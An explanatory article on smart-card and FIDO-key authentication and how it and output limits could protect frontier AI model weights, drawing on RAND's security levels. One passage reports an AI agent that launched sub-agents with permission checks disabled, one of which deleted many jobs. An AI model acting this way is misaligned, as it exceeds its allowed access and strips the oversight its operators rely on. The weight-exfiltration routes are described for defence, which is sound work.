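# Card-and-PIN authentication and the protection of frontier AI model weights and training clusters

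## How a card and a PIN control a login

Card-and-PIN authentication controls who can get into a computer network. The user must have a card with a chip and know a short number, the PIN, which the chip checks before the login can proceed. The US Department of Defense has run one of the best-known systems, the Common Access Card (CAC), since 2000.

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, need to control who can access the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. The weights are produced on a training cluster, a set of linked machines that often contains many thousands of chips. Some proposals for guarding the weights put the main barrier at the login, while others limit what a person can do after logging in or build protection into the machines that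 hold the weights. To judge how much a military identity card could help, a reader needs to know what the card does during a login and how a file of weights differs from the secrets the card was built to protect.

### The Common Access Card

The CAC is about the size of a credit card, with the holder's photograph on the front. It is a military identity card and a building pass, and holders also use it to log in to the department's networks. The project nearly ended early. The Army began testing a multi-purpose card in Hawaii in 1996 but then dropped it, and a handful of Navy enthusiasts picked it up, according to Federal News Network's *10 years later, CAC is securely part of DoD*.

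On November 10, 1999, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre directed the department to adopt a common card. According to a case study from the Smart Card Alliance, an industry group, the department did so because it depended more and more on the internet and its existing identity card was easy to copy (*Department of Defense to issue up to 13 million Common Access Cards*, about 2001). Planners had first proposed giving each person a secret key on a floppy disk. That would have been stronger than a password, but it would have required a new and costly operation to check everyone's identity face to face. The department already had more than 1,500 workstations issuing identity cards, so putting the key on the card let the same offices check identities and issue both.

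The department also considered USB tokens and rated their security as strong, but rejected them partly because they had no room for a photograph. The card shape came from the needs of a military identity card, and a login does not depend on it. Many companies now use FIDO security keys, which are small devices that do a similar job without a photograph.

Storing the secret in a chip matters for the login. GAO's *Electronic Government* (2003), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that a hacker who takes control of a computer may be able to use any secret key stored on it to sign messages in the owner's name, while a key stored on a card is harder to reach.

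The department began issuing cards in October 2000, at the Pentagon and at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. *DoD Issues Time-saving Common Access Cards* (Kozaryn, 2000) put the cost at about $8 each. By November 2002, GAO reported, the department had issued about 1.4 million cards and bought readers and software for about a million computers. Not all cardholders used their cards to log in yet. According to Federal News Network, the military's network command, Joint Task Force-Global Network Operations, ordered faster deployment of card-based login on unclassified networks and web applications in January 2006, and reported in June 2007 that 93 percent of authorized users logged in with the CAC. Even an organization that can issue orders took almost seven years from the first card to reach that figure, and the order covered only unclassified systems.

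The CAC became the model for a civilian counterpart. In August 2004, a presidential directive required federal agencies to adopt a common identity card, now called the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the specification, and the current edition, *FIPS 201-3*, dates from January 2022. It is the clearest public account of how such a card works, and today's CAC follows the same pattern.

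### One login, step by step

The login uses public-key cryptography. The chip holds a secret private key for making signatures and a matching public key for checking them. Anyone may have the public key, because it doesn't help in making signatures.

RSA is a widely used algorithm of this kind. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is the number 7. To sign the number 4, the chip computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. To check the signature, the server computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the number the chip signed. Anyone can break this toy version by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and using the factors to calculate the private key. A real RSA key replaces 33 with a number of about 617 digits (2,048 bits), and nobody has publicly factored a key of that size. Real systems also scramble and pad the message before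 signing it.

The chip on a PIV card generates the private key used for login, and NIST forbids the card from exporting it. A key that the chip uses but never reveals is called a hardware-bound credential. Some smart cards have had flaws in their cryptography, so this rule protects the key only if the chip is sound.

1. The server reads a certificate from the card. A certificate is a signed statement by an issuing authority that a public key belongs to a named person or machine.
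2. The server checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts, that it has not expired, and that the authority has not revoked it.
3. The user types the PIN. The computer passes it to the card, and the chip checks it. If the PIN is right, the chip unlocks the private key.
4. The server sends the card a challenge, a string of random data.
5. The chip signs the challenge with the private key and sends back the signature.
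6. The server checks the signature against the public key in the certificate.
7. The server takes an identifier from the certificate and uses it to look up what this person may do.

The server has to send a new random challenge at each login. If the card signed the same message every time, an eavesdropper could record one signature and use it to log in later. A recorded signature doesn't match a new challenge, so the server rejects it.

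The PIN goes from the keyboard to the card and never reaches the server, which does not need it because the signature shows that the chip accepted a PIN. This is the main difference from a password. A server that checks passwords has to store something to check them against, usually a scrambled version of each one. A thief who copies that database can guess passwords on their own computer, where no lockout applies. A server that checks cards stores names and public keys, but no PINs or private keys, so a thief who copies its records can check signatures but cannot make them.

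The user's own computer usually receives the PIN, since most people type it on an ordinary keyboard. NIST acknowledges that malicious code could get into the devices that capture PINs and leaves the remedy to other standards.

When a card is reported missing, the issuing authority can revoke its certificate. The authority publishes lists of revoked certificates and runs an online service that answers queries about a single certificate. The chip in a revoked card still produces valid signatures, so the login is blocked only if the server checks for revocation in step 2. A server that skips this check will accept a stolen card until the certificate expires. The Department of Defense's *Managing Your Common Access Card (CAC)*, a guide for cardholders archived in 2016, says that lost and stolen cards are revoked immediately, but someone must first notice the loss and report it.

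A PIV card also carries a key that works without a PIN, mainly so that the holder can wave the card at a door. NIST's ratings of the two keys show how much of the protection comes from the PIN. Both keys sit in the same chip and sign challenges in the same way, but NIST places a network login with the PIN-protected key at the top of its three-step assurance scale and one with the PIN-free key at the bottom. In the standard, NIST describes the PIN-free method as offering "low resistance to use of unaltered card by non-owner."

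### The odds of guessing a PIN

A thief who has the card must also guess the PIN. In 2003 Route Fifty's *DOD readies first aid for forgetful cardholders* reported that CAC holders chose PINs of six to eight digits. HID Global's *PIN Policies*, a later manual for software that runs these cards, gives the same range for both CAC and PIV, and NIST sets a minimum of six digits. The Department of Defense locks a CAC after three wrong PINs in a row, but the federal standard lets agencies allow up to ten.

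An n-digit PIN has 10ⁿ possible values, so if the PIN is random, a thief who makes k different guesses has a k/10ⁿ chance of finding it. For a CAC with a six-digit PIN and three tries, that is 3 in 1,000,000, or about 1 in 333,000. If a civilian agency allows ten tries at six digits, the chance is 1 in 100,000. With eight digits and three tries, it falls to about 1 in 33 million.

Most of this protection comes from the lockout. A program that could test a thousand PINs a second would try every six-digit PIN in under 17 minutes, so a six-digit number would be too weak as an ordinary password. It works on a card because the chip itself counts wrong guesses, and a thief has no copy of the chip's contents to test guesses against.

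The limit applies only to consecutive wrong entries, so someone with repeated secret access to a card could guess twice, wait for the owner to log in and reset the count, and then guess twice more. Two guesses a day over 250 working days would make 500 guesses a year, which gives a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a random PIN. This attack is laborious, and anyone with that much access to the owner's desk or computer would do better to watch the owner type the PIN.

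All these figures assume random PINs, but people do not choose PINs randomly. For *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020), Markert, Bailey and colleagues asked people to choose a PIN for unlocking a phone, and collected 1,220 four- and six-digit PINs. They measured how well an attacker would do with 10, 30 or 100 guesses. Six-digit PINs were little or no harder to guess than four-digit ones, and sometimes easier. An attacker with so few guesses tries only the most popular PINs, so the number of unpopular ones hardly matters.

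If, hypothetically, one cardholder in a hundred picked one of the three most common PINs, a thief who tried those three would unlock one stolen card in a hundred, more than 3,000 times the rate for random PINs. The real figure for the CAC may well be lower, because people may take more care over a work card than over a phone, and three guesses are fewer than any limit in the study. But the random-PIN rate of 3 in 1,000,000 is the best case, so it would be misleading as an estimate of the risk for an ordinary cardholder.

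*Tips for Choosing a Strong PIN*, a leaflet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns staff against using birthdays, addresses, phone numbers and runs such as 123456. The holder's date of birth may be printed on the card itself, as it is on the back of one of the specimen military cards in NIST's standard. If the holder used that date as a PIN, anyone who stole the card would have both the card and the PIN needed to log in.

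Advice of this kind helps only a little, though. Markert and colleagues also tested lists of forbidden PINs, including the 2,910 six-digit PINs that Apple's phones warned against, and found that lists of that size did little or nothing to stop an attacker with few guesses. They suggest blocking about a tenth of all possible PINs, or 100,000 six-digit ones. An organization could avoid the problem by assigning random PINs, but people would forget them more often. Forgetting was already a problem with PINs that people chose themselves. An Army program manager told Route Fifty in 2003 that half of the Army's people could be walking around with unusable cards. A holder who forgets a CAC's PIN has to visit an issuing office and match a fingerprint on file before choosing a new one, so a thief can't easily use the reset desk to get around the lockout.

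### What a successful login establishes

The card handles only authentication, which establishes who or what is asking for access. Authorization, which decides what that person or machine may do, begins at step 7 in the sequence above, when the server looks the user up in a list of permissions. NIST gives no technical specification for that list. If an AI company's file system let every employee read the weights, even flawless card logins would protect the weights only from people outside the company.

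A successful login shows that the chip with a particular private key has just signed the server's challenge, and that someone gave the chip the right PIN. It does not show who typed the PIN, because the holder may have lent or lost the card and may have told a colleague the number. Mary Dixon, who directed the Department of Defense's Access Card Office, therefore overstated what the card does when she told Kozaryn in 2000 that it lets its holders prove they are who they say they are. The department threatens a fine or imprisonment for lending a card, which is a sensible rule because the chip cannot prevent lending.

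The login also doesn't show the server when someone typed the PIN. NIST's standard allows an unlocked card to use its login key repeatedly without asking for the PIN again. A signature may therefore result from a click by the user, or from a request by some program running on the user's machine while the card is in the reader. The same standard requires the holder to authenticate to the card every time it uses the key that signs documents. The designers evidently thought that signing a document should require a deliberate act and that opening another network connection should not. A company that uses such cards to guard model weights would have to decide whether a request to copy the weights is more like signing a document or opening a connection.

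A fingerprint can help confirm who is using the card. Some cards accept one in place of the PIN, and NIST describes fingerprint, face and iris checks for doors and local workstations. For logins across a network, NIST lists only the two signing keys. No login check, biometric or otherwise, shows why someone wants access, so an employee who has decided to steal a file produces a signature as valid as an honest colleague's.

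Many systems never handle the card. Under the arrangement NIST recommends between agencies, the user logs in to a central identity service with the card, and the service then sends each application a short-lived signed message confirming the user's identity. The application's security therefore depends on how well the identity service protects its ability to issue these messages.

### Model weights and where they sit

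Model weights are harder to protect than a private key because they are far too large to fit on a card. RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts for a study of how to secure weights. It put the size of frontier models in terabytes and expected it to grow. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The first CAC had 32 kilobytes of memory, so storing those weights would take about 60 million cards.

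The difference in how private keys and model weights are used matters more than the difference in their size. A private key can stay inside one chip because other systems need only its signatures. Weights must be in readable form in the memory of the processors that run the model, and a large model needs many processors at once. A cluster therefore cannot isolate the weights from the machines that run the model in the way a card isolates its key from the rest of the system.

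During training, software spreads the weights across the cluster's chips and repeatedly adjusts them. At intervals it saves a full copy, called a checkpoint, to storage servers so that the developer does not lose the whole run if hardware fails. Scheduling software starts and stops the jobs, researchers launch experiments, and administrators make repairs. The CAC's design covers the staff, who can insert a card and type a PIN. But programs do nearly all of the reading and writing, around the clock and with nobody present to log in for them. They authenticate with workload identities, which are credentials that belong to a program or machine rather than a person.

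After training, the copies spread. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection:

- the training run;
- research on the finished model, such as further training for a special purpose;
- the developer's own internal use;
- the public service through which customers send in requests;
- installations that another organization runs on its own machines.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with authorized access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

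Much of the dispute depends on the difference between running a model and copying it. A customer who runs a model sends it text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. Most work inside the company is similar, and RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require free access to the whole file. The distinction is imperfect because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them, though this takes further training, while a copied file is ready to use.

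Someone who copies the file escapes all of the developer's controls. The file is worth stealing because training a model costs far more than using it. RAND cites a reported $78 million for the computing that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimate of under half a cent for every thousand tokens the model processes (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, which are for an old model, the cost of training would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use.

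Copied weights also can't be revoked. When a soldier loses a CAC, the department can cancel its certificates the same day, and the card can no longer be used to log in. A copied set of weights runs without any server's approval, so whoever holds it can keep using it. According to RAND, which cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024. A login system for weights therefore has to meet a stricter standard than the CAC does, because the military can repair many CAC failures afterward.

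### The five RAND security levels

The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to protect against a stronger class of attacker than the one before and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

- **SL1** is a system that can likely stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who send the same crude attack to everyone.
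- **SL2** can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, meaning individual hackers of some skill, or capable groups that are not trying especially hard.
- **SL3** can likely stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** can likely stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations, of the sort that they are able to carry out more than a hundred times a year.
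- **SL5** could plausibly claim to stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND itself changes the wording from "likely" to "plausibly" at SL5. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet reach that level. The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require and disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a determined major state.

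RAND expects multi-factor login at SL1 and adds hardware security keys at SL2 for sensitive interactions with the weights. It notes that SL2 does not account for insiders, whom it calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level to account for them, so the attacker there may be an employee with a valid card and the right PIN.

RAND also lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribery to an armed break-in, and classes four of them as theft or misuse of credentials. The count does not measure how often thieves use each method, so a few common methods could matter more than many rare ones. But the methods are largely independent ways to reach the same file, so extra spending against one group does not make up for a gap in another.

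## The case for hardware keys at every login

Supporters of hardware keys at every login start from how intruders get in. In March 2007 Lieutenant General Charles Croom, the head of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, told a congressional hearing that passwords had been the "number one way" in. He ranked software flaws second and badly configured computers third, according to the published hearing record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request on Information Technology* (2009). A defense official told Government Technology that anyone who obtained a password could get in.

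Passwords are easy to steal in bulk and easy to sell. One fake login page can collect hundreds in an afternoon, and each works from anywhere until its owner changes it. A thief can't copy a hardware-bound credential. He has to steal the devices one at a time, and each victim will probably notice. The argument is stronger for an AI company because nobody can revoke a copied set of weights, which makes keeping thieves out more important than catching them later.

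In November 2026 the Pentagon's IT agency, DISA, was looking for a company to build a new identity and access management system, which it called "the critical first layer" of its zero-trust design (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). In a zero-trust design, users must establish who they are for each resource, even if they are already on the internal network.

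The case depends on stolen logins being a leading way for attackers to get in. Croom's ranking gave no counts and described one network almost twenty years ago, so it can't establish whether this is true for an AI company today. But there is at least one close precedent, Operation Aurora, in which attackers took trade secrets from Google and other leading US companies. RAND attributes it to a targeted phishing campaign.

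### How a FIDO key defeats a fake login page

In a phishing attack, the attacker lures someone to a copy of a real login page. Requiring a code sent to the victim's phone stops an attacker who has only the password, so attackers began relaying both. The victim types the password and the code into the fake page, and the attacker's software enters them on the real page a few seconds later.

A FIDO security key stops the relay by tying each signature to a web address. If an attacker copies a company's login page from login.example.com to login-example.com, a signature made for the copy won't work on the real page.

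1. When the employee first registers the device, it creates a key pair for login.example.com alone. The company's server stores the public key.
2. At each login, the server sends a random challenge.
3. The browser adds the address of the page it is connected to. The employee doesn't type the address and can't get it wrong.
4. The device finds the key pair for that address and waits for the employee to touch it.
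5. The device signs the challenge and the address together, and the server checks both.

On the fake page, the browser supplies login-example.com, for which the device has no key. Even if the employee had registered the device there, its signature would cover the wrong address and the real server would reject it. The attacker gets nothing usable even if the employee is fooled. This meets the definition of phishing resistance in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, which requires the protection to work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in).

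Both FIDO keys and the older CAC resist phishing, and NIST considers the CAC's method the more secure of the two. When a CAC holder logs in over an encrypted web connection, the card signs data that includes the messages that set up that connection. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the victim and another to the real server, and their setup messages differ, so a signature made for one fails on the other. The protection holds even if the attacker has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real site's address, which could get past a browser and therefore a FIDO key. Such an attack is much harder than setting up a lookalike page, however, and FIDO keys have practical advantages, since they need no card reader and their owners need no certificate authority.

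The touch is a more important difference because it blocks the silent signature requests that a malicious program can make to an unlocked CAC. NIST calls this kind of deliberate response "authentication intent" and accepts pressing a button or reinserting the device as proof. A face scan by a phone's front camera doesn't always qualify, because the camera may capture the owner's face while the owner is doing something else.

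Anyone holding the key can touch its button, including a thief, so organizations pair the key with a password or with a PIN that the device checks. When the device checks a PIN, NIST's current guideline requires the user to enter it, or provide a fingerprint or other biometric, at every authentication, which is stricter than the federal card standard.

### What an attacker needs to defeat each method

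NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set three assurance levels for logging in to government systems over a network. The highest, AAL3, requires a method that resists phishing and a private key that stays in protected hardware. The table compares four common login methods by what an attacker would have to obtain.

| Method | Attacker at a distance | Thief on the spot | Resists phishing | Can reach AAL3 |
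|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC with PIN | Control of the user's computer while the card is in it | The card and the PIN | Yes | Yes |
| FIDO key with PIN | Control of the user's computer, and a touch from the user | The key and the PIN | Yes | Yes, with suitable hardware |
| Synced passkey | Control of the account that copies the passkey between devices | An enrolled phone or laptop and a way to unlock it | Yes | No |
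| Password and texted code | The password and one fresh code | The password and the phone | No | No |

The texted code is the weakest of these because an attacker can obtain it without guessing. Relaying a code takes seconds, and the code may stay valid for up to ten minutes. An attacker can also persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. Guessing is unlikely to succeed, since NIST requires at least six random digits and caps consecutive failures at 100, which gives a guesser at most a 1 in 10,000 chance with a six-digit code. Codes sent over the telephone network are the only method NIST currently classes as "restricted", which means an organization using them has to offer an alternative and plan for their replacement.

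Codes from an app or a small hardware token avoid the phone network, but a user can still type them into a fake page. The server must also hold a copy of the secret that generates each user's codes, so someone who steals those secrets can produce valid codes for everyone. With a CAC or a FIDO key, the server holds only public keys. NIST has also stopped accepting a method in which the user compares two codes and taps "approve", because attackers send repeated requests until a tired user approves one.

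A passkey is a FIDO login key, often kept on a phone or laptop instead of a separate device. A cloud service copies a synced passkey to the owner's other devices, so the owner can lose a phone without losing the account. A synced passkey resists fake pages as well as a hardware key does, but its private key can leave the device, so NIST allows it only up to AAL2, the middle of three authentication assurance levels. If an engineer used a synced passkey to reach model weights, the weights' safety would depend partly on how well a cloud provider protected the engineer's account and its recovery process.

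Other agencies follow much the same order. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, ranks the PIV card first and FIDO methods second. It ranks codes sent by text, voice or email last, and allows them only where nothing better is feasible and its security chief has accepted the risk in writing. Including email is odd, since NIST forbids using it to send login codes.

### What the Pentagon accepts instead of the CAC

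The Pentagon now allows a fair number of alternative ways to log in, but the Department of Defense's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) for Unclassified & Secret DoD Networks* (2025), a memo signed that October, keeps the department's certificates as the primary method and requires them wherever users can obtain and use them. According to Federal News Network's *DoD memo’s use cases clarify mission impact of new policies on PKI* (2026), the memo makes clear that the credential matters and the plastic card is only a container for it. The people quoted in that article work for Yubico, which sells hardware keys that can hold the credential instead.

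Where certificates are impractical, officials may approve a substitute from a list:

- **FIDO methods:** Yubico's YubiKey hardware keys and passkeys in Microsoft's Authenticator app.
- **Code tokens:** small devices from RSA and SafeNet that display a one-time code.
- **Other apps:** Okta Verify, in a version that uses cryptographic keys, and MobileConnect, which the Army and Air Force issue.
- **Special cases:** a tap-and-go system for medical devices, and a product for one separate unclassified network.

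Users can access sensitive unclassified data with any of these except the special cases. They can also access Secret systems with YubiKeys and the two code tokens, but only after logging on to the Secret network with a department certificate. The department rates the CAC at AAL3 and expects a substitute issued on the basis of a CAC to rate AAL2.

The Pentagon's list is weak support for phishing-resistant logins, because it allows RSA and SafeNet tokens for the same uses as a YubiKey. Those tokens produce codes that people type, which NIST does not count as phishing-resistant. Smith (2025), in *Pentagon Issues New Guidance on Alternative Login Methods for DOW Systems*, notes that the memo doesn't require phishing resistance, even though Congress has pressed the department to drop weaker methods. The memo does forbid logins with only a password, except in listed cases such as emergency accounts.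 It covers only people, not the programs and machines that do most of the reading and writing on a training cluster.

The department's contractors are further behind. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind the FIDO standards, told the department in August that many of them still use logins that attackers can phish. The alliance has an interest in saying so, but it was also arguing for the CAC's certificates, which compete with its own standard.

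### The evidence from the Pentagon

In the same submission, the alliance cited the best-known statistic in favor of card logins, the sharp fall in intrusions into Defense networks once the CAC became mandatory. The figure usually quoted, 46 percent, appears in FCW's *CAC use nearly halves DOD network intrusions, Croom says* (2007), which reports a speech Croom gave that January. He said that successful intrusions had fallen 46 percent in the past year because staff had to log in to unclassified networks with their cards. At the hearing two months later he was a little more careful, saying that "in our estimates" the card alone had cut intrusions by at least that much. He did not explain how DISA had separated the card's effect from that of other factors.

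Other security practices were changing too. Croom told the committee that his organization issued 18 software patches in a year when it began, about three years earlier, and 19 in January 2007 alone. It had also locked down the settings on its computers. Nextgov's *Successful cyberattacks against DOD drop* (2007) reported from the same hearing that successful attacks fell from about 130 in January 2005 to about 40 in January 2007, and that Croom credited both better configuration and card logins.

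If successful attacks fell by 46 percent during 2006 and ended the year at about 40 a month, they began it at about 74 a month. They would then have fallen by 43 percent during 2005, from 130 a month to 74, before the January 2006 order to speed up card logins. This rough estimate assumes that both sets of figures count the same kind of event, which may be wrong. If they do, attacks were already falling almost as fast before the order as after it, and the card deserves less credit than the usual quotation suggests.

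Croom's account of how the attackers reacted is better evidence. He said that as soon as the department brought in the cards, it saw a significant increase in emails designed to trick people into giving up their passwords. This would be expected if guessing and reusing passwords had stopped working on most systems and attackers were hunting for the passwords that remained. Some passwords did remain. According to FCW, National Guard and reserve units lacked the equipment for card logins, and Croom wanted a three-star general to approve any use of the web-based email that many of them relied on.

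In *Secure and usable enterprise authentication*, Theofanos, Garfinkel and Choong (2016) compared survey answers from 26,691 Department of Defense employees with answers from 4,573 Department of Commerce employees. They concluded that smart cards were more secure and easier to use than passwords alone. The benefit extended to systems in the same organizations that still used only passwords, perhaps because people take better care of their passwords when they have fewer to remember.

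The main weakness of the design is that nobody assigned the cards at random, and soldiers and Commerce officials differ in training, discipline and the attention they get from foreign spies. Large samples don't fix this. A survey also records only what employees know and report about their habits, so it can't count intruders who got in unnoticed. The usability finding is more reliable, because users are the right people to ask about it. It also matters in practice. Theofanos and colleagues found that the share of logins using cards ranged from 0 to 95 percent across federal agencies, when the government had issued more than 5.4 million cards.

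### The evidence from Google and Cloudflare

Google began requiring physical security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told the security journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since had a work account successfully phished. Google gave no figure for the years before, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also had a commercial interest in the result, since it announced its own security key the same week. Still, a company of that size attracts constant phishing, and a year and a half without one confirmed success is unlikely to be luck.

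In a study of Google accounts that Google published in 2019 with New York University and the University of California, San Diego, texted codes blocked 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. Targeted attacks are the relevant threat to model weights, and texted codes would let through about one in four of them.

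The clearest test came in the summer of 2022, when attackers sent employees of many technology companies text messages linking to copies of their companies' login pages. At Twilio, which provides messaging services to other businesses, some employees entered their login details, and the attackers used them to reach the data of 209 customers. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, was attacked in a very similar way at about the same time. At least 76 of its employees got the messages within a minute, and three typed their passwords into the fake page. The page immediately passed each password to the attackers and then asked for a one-time code. Cloudflare's employees had no such codes because the company had issued everyone a FIDO key, so the attackers could not log in with the three valid passwords they had collected.

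Although two companies are a small sample and surely differed in other ways, this case shows how a hardware key stopped an attack, which the Pentagon's totals do not. The messages got past Cloudflare's filters and some of its staff fell for the trick, but the attack failed at the step that the hardware key protects. Twilio later gave FIDO keys to all its employees.

There is therefore strong evidence that hardware keys stop phishing, but much weaker evidence on how much they reduce intrusions overall, since the only prominent figure is Croom's estimate.

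### Putting a hardware key in front of the weights

At SL1, RAND accepts a password with a texted code or an authentication app. At SL2, it adds hardware keys for every "sensitive interaction", which covers direct access to the weights, any code that can reach them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security. An employee must use the key for each such interaction, or at least for any attempted more than a short time after the last authentication, for which RAND suggests 60 seconds.

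Under the 60-second version, someone doing sensitive work continuously for an hour would touch the key about 60 times. That is tiresome, but it limits how long an attacker who has taken over the employee's computer can act before needing another touch. However, the rule controls only when an action starts. Copying two terabytes of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, and a single copy command could finish on one touch. Preventing that requires limits on what a logged-in person can do.

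RAND also wants the stored weights encrypted, with decryption keys that are themselves unavailable without authentication. A company could combine the two requirements by using a key-management service, a hardened system that stores encryption keys and releases them only under set conditions:

1. When a training run ends, software encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit data key. The key-management service encrypts the data key under a master key that never leaves the service, and the software erases the readable copies of the weights and the data key.
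2. A researcher who needs the model sends the service a request that names the model and the machine that will run it.
3. The service replies with a challenge computed from the request and a fresh random number.
4. The researcher enters a PIN and touches the FIDO key, which signs the challenge.
5. The service checks the signature, confirms that the challenge is less than 60 seconds old, and looks up whether this researcher may use this model on this machine.
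6. The service decrypts the data key and sends it over an encrypted channel to the named machine. The researcher's laptop never receives it.
7. The machine decrypts the weights into its memory, and the service records who asked for what.

If the weights are encrypted, a thief who copies the storage disks gets only scrambled data, and so does an administrator who can read every file on the storage server. RAND describes the aim as "cryptographic protection beyond just programmatic access control". Encrypted weights stay unreadable even if someone gets around the software that enforces permissions and copies them elsewhere.

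The design moves the risk to the key-management service. The service's software checks the signature in step 5, so an attacker who controlled the service could skip the check. Some FIDO devices would let a company close this gap by deriving the decryption key partly from a secret inside the device. Decryption would then be impossible without the device, but losing the device could mean losing the weights, so the company would have to enroll several devices and guard the spares.

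The researcher also can't see what the FIDO key is signing, since most keys have no screen. Malware on the laptop could replace the researcher's request with its own and wait for the researcher to touch the key. The touch shows that a person was present, but not that they wanted to approve that particular request.

A program can't physically touch a hardware key. When a customer-facing server restarts and needs the model weights again, the key-management service has to release the data key that decrypts them based only on the server's workload identity. The company can still require a hardware key from anyone who changes the list of machines allowed to receive the data key this way. That protects the list but doesn't stop an attacker who breaks into a machine already on it.

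RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, so these measures aren't meant to stop an authorized employee who steals the weights. The service's log would record the employee's name, but quite possibly after a copy of the weights had left the building.

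## The case for limiting what a logged-in person can do

A card login either grants access or denies it. Some security designers argue that for model weights, granting access this way allows too much, because a logged-in person can copy the whole file with one command. They would design the system assuming that someone with a valid login will eventually try to take the weights.

The user of a logged-in account could be a disgruntled employee, an intruder working through an honest employee's open session, or an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks with whatever access a person has given it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about a report by the developer of the Claude models, describes a case involving an agent. An employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led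 it to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A better login would not have prevented the deletion, because an employee had started the original agent.

An output limit caps how much data can leave the system that holds the weights. The case for one is strong because it also works against attacks that nobody has foreseen. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. A hardware key stops phishing but not bribery, while an output limit restricts what a thief can take through either one, or through a flaw in the server's software. The guarantee holds only if the cap covers every way out, including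 disks that people carry out of the building.

RAND bases much of SL3, its first level that accounts for insiders, on this idea. At that level, designers have to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. The attackers may be insiders, know of unpublished software flaws, or have studied the system for longer than its developers did.

### Three ways to use weights without reading them

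Under SL3, even authorized employees can't read the weights directly. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make another copy for convenience. At SL2, RAND already requires that weights be stored only on servers, but *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes also keep them on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A limit on the data center's output doesn't protect those copies.

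Anyone who works with the weights must use an interface that makes copying them difficult. RAND proposes three kinds of interface and lets security teams reject them or add others.

The first limit is to allow only a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed. The public service can use a function that accepts text and returns only the model's output. Researchers who train the model further can use two others. One accepts input in the numerical form the model works with and returns the final layer's results. The other carries the corrections used in training back through the model, from the final layer to the input. Neither of these two functions returns the weights.

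Reviewing such functions takes skill, because a harmless-looking one can leak all the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time. A thief could write a script to call it for every weight, and at a million calls a second, a trillion weights would take less than 12 days. RAND also warns against letting engineers run the model with their own loss function. A loss function normally scores how badly the model is doing, but an engineer could write one that returns the value of a chosen weight instead.

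The second kind of interface lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits what comes back. The server has one connection that only accepts code and data, and another that only returns results, slowly. Researchers get much more freedom than with reviewed functions, and the security team only has to make sure that data can leave the server only through the slow connection, rather than predict every trick.

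The third kind is an isolated room. Engineers inside can read the weights freely, but the computers have no outside network connection and no working ports or wireless links, and nobody may carry a storage device in or out. The design relies on people being unable to take out much data without such a device. Printed at one character for every four bits, 100 gigabytes would fill about 67 million pages. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the protection depends on how thoroughly people are searched at the door. RAND expects such searches to get harder and considers the room costly to scale up.

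Companies also have legitimate reasons to copy the weights, such as opening a new data center. RAND recommends that several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, approve a fixed number of copies each time. The copies should stay inside the same access controls, and the system should record each one.

### How long a theft takes under an output limit

The time a theft takes is the amount of data the thief needs divided by the rate at which the thief can copy it out. That amount is smaller than the model's file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models still perform decently at 4 bits, so a thief can leave behind three-quarters of the data. Many models are also divided into parts called experts, and RAND suggests that even a quarter of such a model might have dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions shrink a two-terabyte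 file to 125 gigabytes, a sixteenth of its size. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the data in the file.

RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get an output quota of 1 gigabyte a month. A thief with one account would then need 100 months, or more than eight years, to steal a one-terabyte model with an effective size of 100 gigabytes. RAND also suggests a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota, for example 50. A thief who controlled all 50 would need only two months.

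RAND's example of a limit on total output is much stricter. It would keep all users' combined output below 1 percent of the size of the weights each year, which is 10 gigabytes for this model. Fifty researchers using their full quotas would take out 600 gigabytes. To stay within the total, they would have to average about 17 megabytes a month each. A company could still offer the larger quotas, since many researchers won't use theirs, but it would also need to enforce the overall limit by cutting everyone off once their combined output reached it.

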